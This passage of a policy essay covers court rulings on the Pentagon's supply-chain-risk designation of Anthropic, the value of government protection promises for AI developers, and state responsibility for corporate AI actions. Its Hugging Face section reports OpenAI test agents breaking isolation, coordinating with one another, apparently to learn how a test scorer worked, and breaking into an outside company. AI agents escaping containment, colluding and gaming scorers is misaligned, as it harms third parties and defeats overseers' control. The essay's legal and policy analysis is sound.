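Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could get into a model the military was already using, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other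 "black box" models. Its remaining reason was that it didn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized the Pentagon in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority considered the company's motive irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"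 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The government maintained that the two designations were separate actions, so one could remain in effect even if the other was struck down, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

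The appeals court's fear has some basis, because a company that cannot alter a deployed model can still change the next version. But that fear is a better reason to buy from another supplier than to apply a label meant for saboteurs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors. CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but any company that sells to the Pentagon under restrictive terms now has reason to worry.

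### A promise that depends on goodwill

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by June the government was treating Anthropic as too dangerous for government use and its models as too dangerous for foreigners. The same government would decide whether to defend the company against a foreign attack.

President Trump's ban came two days before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Courts are therefore least likely to restrain the government in wartime, when a company would most need the government's help.

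A developer has to consider how likely the government is to keep its promise of protection before accepting any conditions. Suppose protection would be worth $500 million a year if the promise held, and the conditions would cost $200 million. The developer should accept if the promise is more than 40 percent likely to hold. But the conditions may also give officials new ways to hurt the company. If there is a 10 percent chance that officials will use them to do $2 billion of damage, the expected cost rises to $400 million, and the promise has to be more than 80 percent likely to hold.

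The basic protections depend less on the government's goodwill, because the United States would respond to a missile strike on its own soil whatever it thought of the owner. Goodwill matters more for extras such as intelligence briefings, help with vetting staff, insurance and a promise to defend sites abroad. Officials could quietly withhold most of these, and the company might never find out.

Congress could make the bargain more reliable by writing both sides of it into law. The statute could list the conditions for protection, require notice and a hearing before the government withdraws it, and forbid the government to withdraw it because a company criticized officials or declined a contract. The government would still need an emergency power to act against a developer that had become dangerous. A short time limit on that power, followed by court review, would leave less room for retaliation.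 These rules would help against a hostile official, but not against a president who was unwilling to risk a war for the company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A protected company can also be the attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

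Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models. The company did not know who was responsible and had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI came forward five days later. According to Fortune (2026), it had apparently learned that its agents had hacked an outside company only when it saw the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

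Both companies were American, so the incident stayed domestic. If the victim had been a Chinese platform that worked with Chinese government agencies, investigators in Beijing might have traced the attack to OpenAI's computers before OpenAI understood what had happened. China would have had little reason to believe an American denial, even an honest one. An admission by OpenAI might not have settled the matter either, since The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the attacker's and the victim's accounts of how the agents got in differed materially.

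### When a state answers for a company

A state is not normally responsible for what its companies do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions in 2001. A state can also be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm.

| Ground for responsibility | Example | Does it fit the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| The company acts on the state's instructions or under its control | An agency orders a company to hack a foreign server | No |
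| The company exercises governmental authority under the state's law | A private firm runs a prison | No |
| The state adopts the act as its own | Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure of the American embassy in 1979 | Only if Washington endorsed it |
| The state fails to stop harm that it knew or should have known about | Canada and the Trail smelter | Probably not, on the known facts |

The test for state control is demanding. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels. The court still did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Testing OpenAI's models or briefing its staff is much less involvement than the United States had with the contras.

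A foreign victim's more promising claim is that the state failed to prevent the harm. Fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, however, and governments disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace. A state that has such a duty must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but it doesn't have to guarantee that none occurs. In July 2026 the US government seems to have had no warning, so it would have been hard to blame for the first intrusion, though easier to blame for a second.

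OpenAI built and ran the agents, so it is natural to treat their acts as OpenAI's, even though no employee chose the target. A government that ran such agents could hardly escape responsibility by saying they had exceeded their instructions.

### Whether protection strengthens a rival's claim

A promise to defend a company adds almost nothing to the legal case that the company acts for the state. States have long protected their citizens and businesses abroad without becoming responsible for everything those citizens and businesses do.

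Partnerships and conditions matter more, because they affect what the government knows and what it can stop. If the NSA had tested OpenAI's agents and found that they often escaped, a foreign victim could ask why the NSA let the tests continue. Inspection and a say over releases would reduce moral hazard, but they would also make it harder for the government to claim it didn't know about the risks. That is no reason to avoid them, because a government that refused to look at its companies' work would have a stronger legal defense but more accidents to answer for.

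A state's responsibility for a partner company's actions also depends on what it asked the company to do. Officials who ask OpenAI to measure a model's hacking ability have not asked it to hack anyone. But if U.S. officials chose a foreign target and OpenAI's agents attacked it, the United States would be responsible.

Rivals may not observe these distinctions. Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* describes how American cloud companies voluntarily stopped taking new Russian customers in 2022, and how the Treasury made them drop their remaining Russian clients in 2024. She concludes that such companies can become instruments of state power whether they choose to or not. A Chinese official who remembers this, and who has read that the White House decides who may use the newest models, could easily assume that an attack by OpenAI's agents had official approval. Harding's declaration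 would strengthen that suspicion. If the United States treats an attack on OpenAI as an attack on itself, a rival will be tempted to argue that it is also responsible for attacks by OpenAI, an argument that is legally weak but could be effective in a crisis.

Governments could instead agree to answer for their companies. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for private activities in space and must authorize and supervise them. With a similar treaty on AI, a foreign victim would know which government to approach. The United States is unlikely to accept one soon, because it would then have a strong reason to license developers openly, which the June order disclaims.

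### Only the state may strike back

American law forbids companies to hack back partly because a private attack can start an international crisis. The Hugging Face incident created much of that danger without anyone at OpenAI deciding to attack. The June order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access, so it is poorly suited to this kind of accident. Washington could address such accidents by requiring developers, as a condition of protection, to contain their agents, keep complete logs and report an escape to the government within hours. It could then warn the victim's government before that government drew its own conclusions.

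The government would also have to limit what it defends. If Chinese operators had disabled OpenAI's servers to stop the attack, a literal version of Harding's declaration would have called for decisive force against the victim. Insurers exclude losses that a customer causes deliberately, but the declaration would need a broader exception that allows a proportionate response to any attack the protected company started, even by accident, as happened here. Without that exception, OpenAI would also have less reason to worry about poor containment.

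Defensive agents are harder to restrict. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and other companies will want agents that can stop an attack as it happens. An agent told to stop an intruder might break into the computer the attack came from, which could belong to a hospital whose machines the attacker had taken over. Agents act in seconds, which is too fast for written approval of each operation, as in the August 2026 program. Developers would therefore have to build the limit into the agents, for example by giving them no means of acting outside the company's network.
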